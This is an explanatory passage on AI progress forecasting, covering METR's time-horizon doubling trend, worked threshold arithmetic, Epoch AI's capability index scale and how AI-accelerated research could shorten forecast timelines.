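By 2025, many forecasters had stopped converting loss into ability and had begun extrapolating trends in measured ability. The most influential measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months since 2024.

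This removes the step from loss to task performance and includes gains from reinforcement learning and reasoning. But a forecaster still has to choose which task length matters. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures team, which forecasts AI progress, put the horizon needed for serious self-improvement at a few weeks to a few months. It warns that the equivalent point on METR's chart could be quite different.

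Suppose a model can complete tasks that take one working day. Reaching two weeks (ten working days) takes 3.3 doublings, and reaching three months takes about six. The model would reach these thresholds in 23 and 42 months if the doubling time is seven months, or in 13 and 24 months if it is four. The dates depend on the threshold and the slope, as they did in the Direct Approach, but the errors are smaller because the trend needs to continue for only a few doublings.

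The unit can also make progress seem to accelerate. If each additional ECI point multiplies the time horizon by the same amount, steady progress in points becomes exponential growth in hours. Each doubling then adds more hours than all the earlier doublings combined, even though it adds the same number of points as any other. Because both units describe the same models, the upward curve in hours can't by itself show that AI research is speeding up.

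Forecasts that extend the ECI have a clearer record. Extending the six-point annual trend for models without reasoning from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 in June 2024 gives a best score of about 142 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. The earlier trend was a reasonable summary of the data, but it missed by about 20 points because developers found a different way to improve their models. Scores could rise above or fall below the 14-point trend for the same reason.

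The ECI scale also has no built-in threshold for transformative AI. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a score of 180 would mean good results on harder benchmarks but would not by itself show that a system is transformative. A forecaster who chooses a threshold has to explain what a model with that score could do.

Some forecasts now depend mainly on how much AI speeds up AI research, and faster research changes the slope of every other trend. The main change in Davidson's 2023 version of Cotra's model was to add this feedback loop, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

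The measurements are still too imprecise to settle the date. METR's range for Anthropic runs from 30% faster to three times as fast, so two years of research at the old pace would take anywhere from 8 to 18 months. Extrapolating from even the central estimate assumes that the speed-up applies to all the work that limits progress. If AI doubles the speed of writing code but researchers still wait as long for training runs, the overall gain is smaller. If AI also finds ways to learn more from each run, the gain could be larger, and a constant estimated from this year's projects would be too low for next year's.
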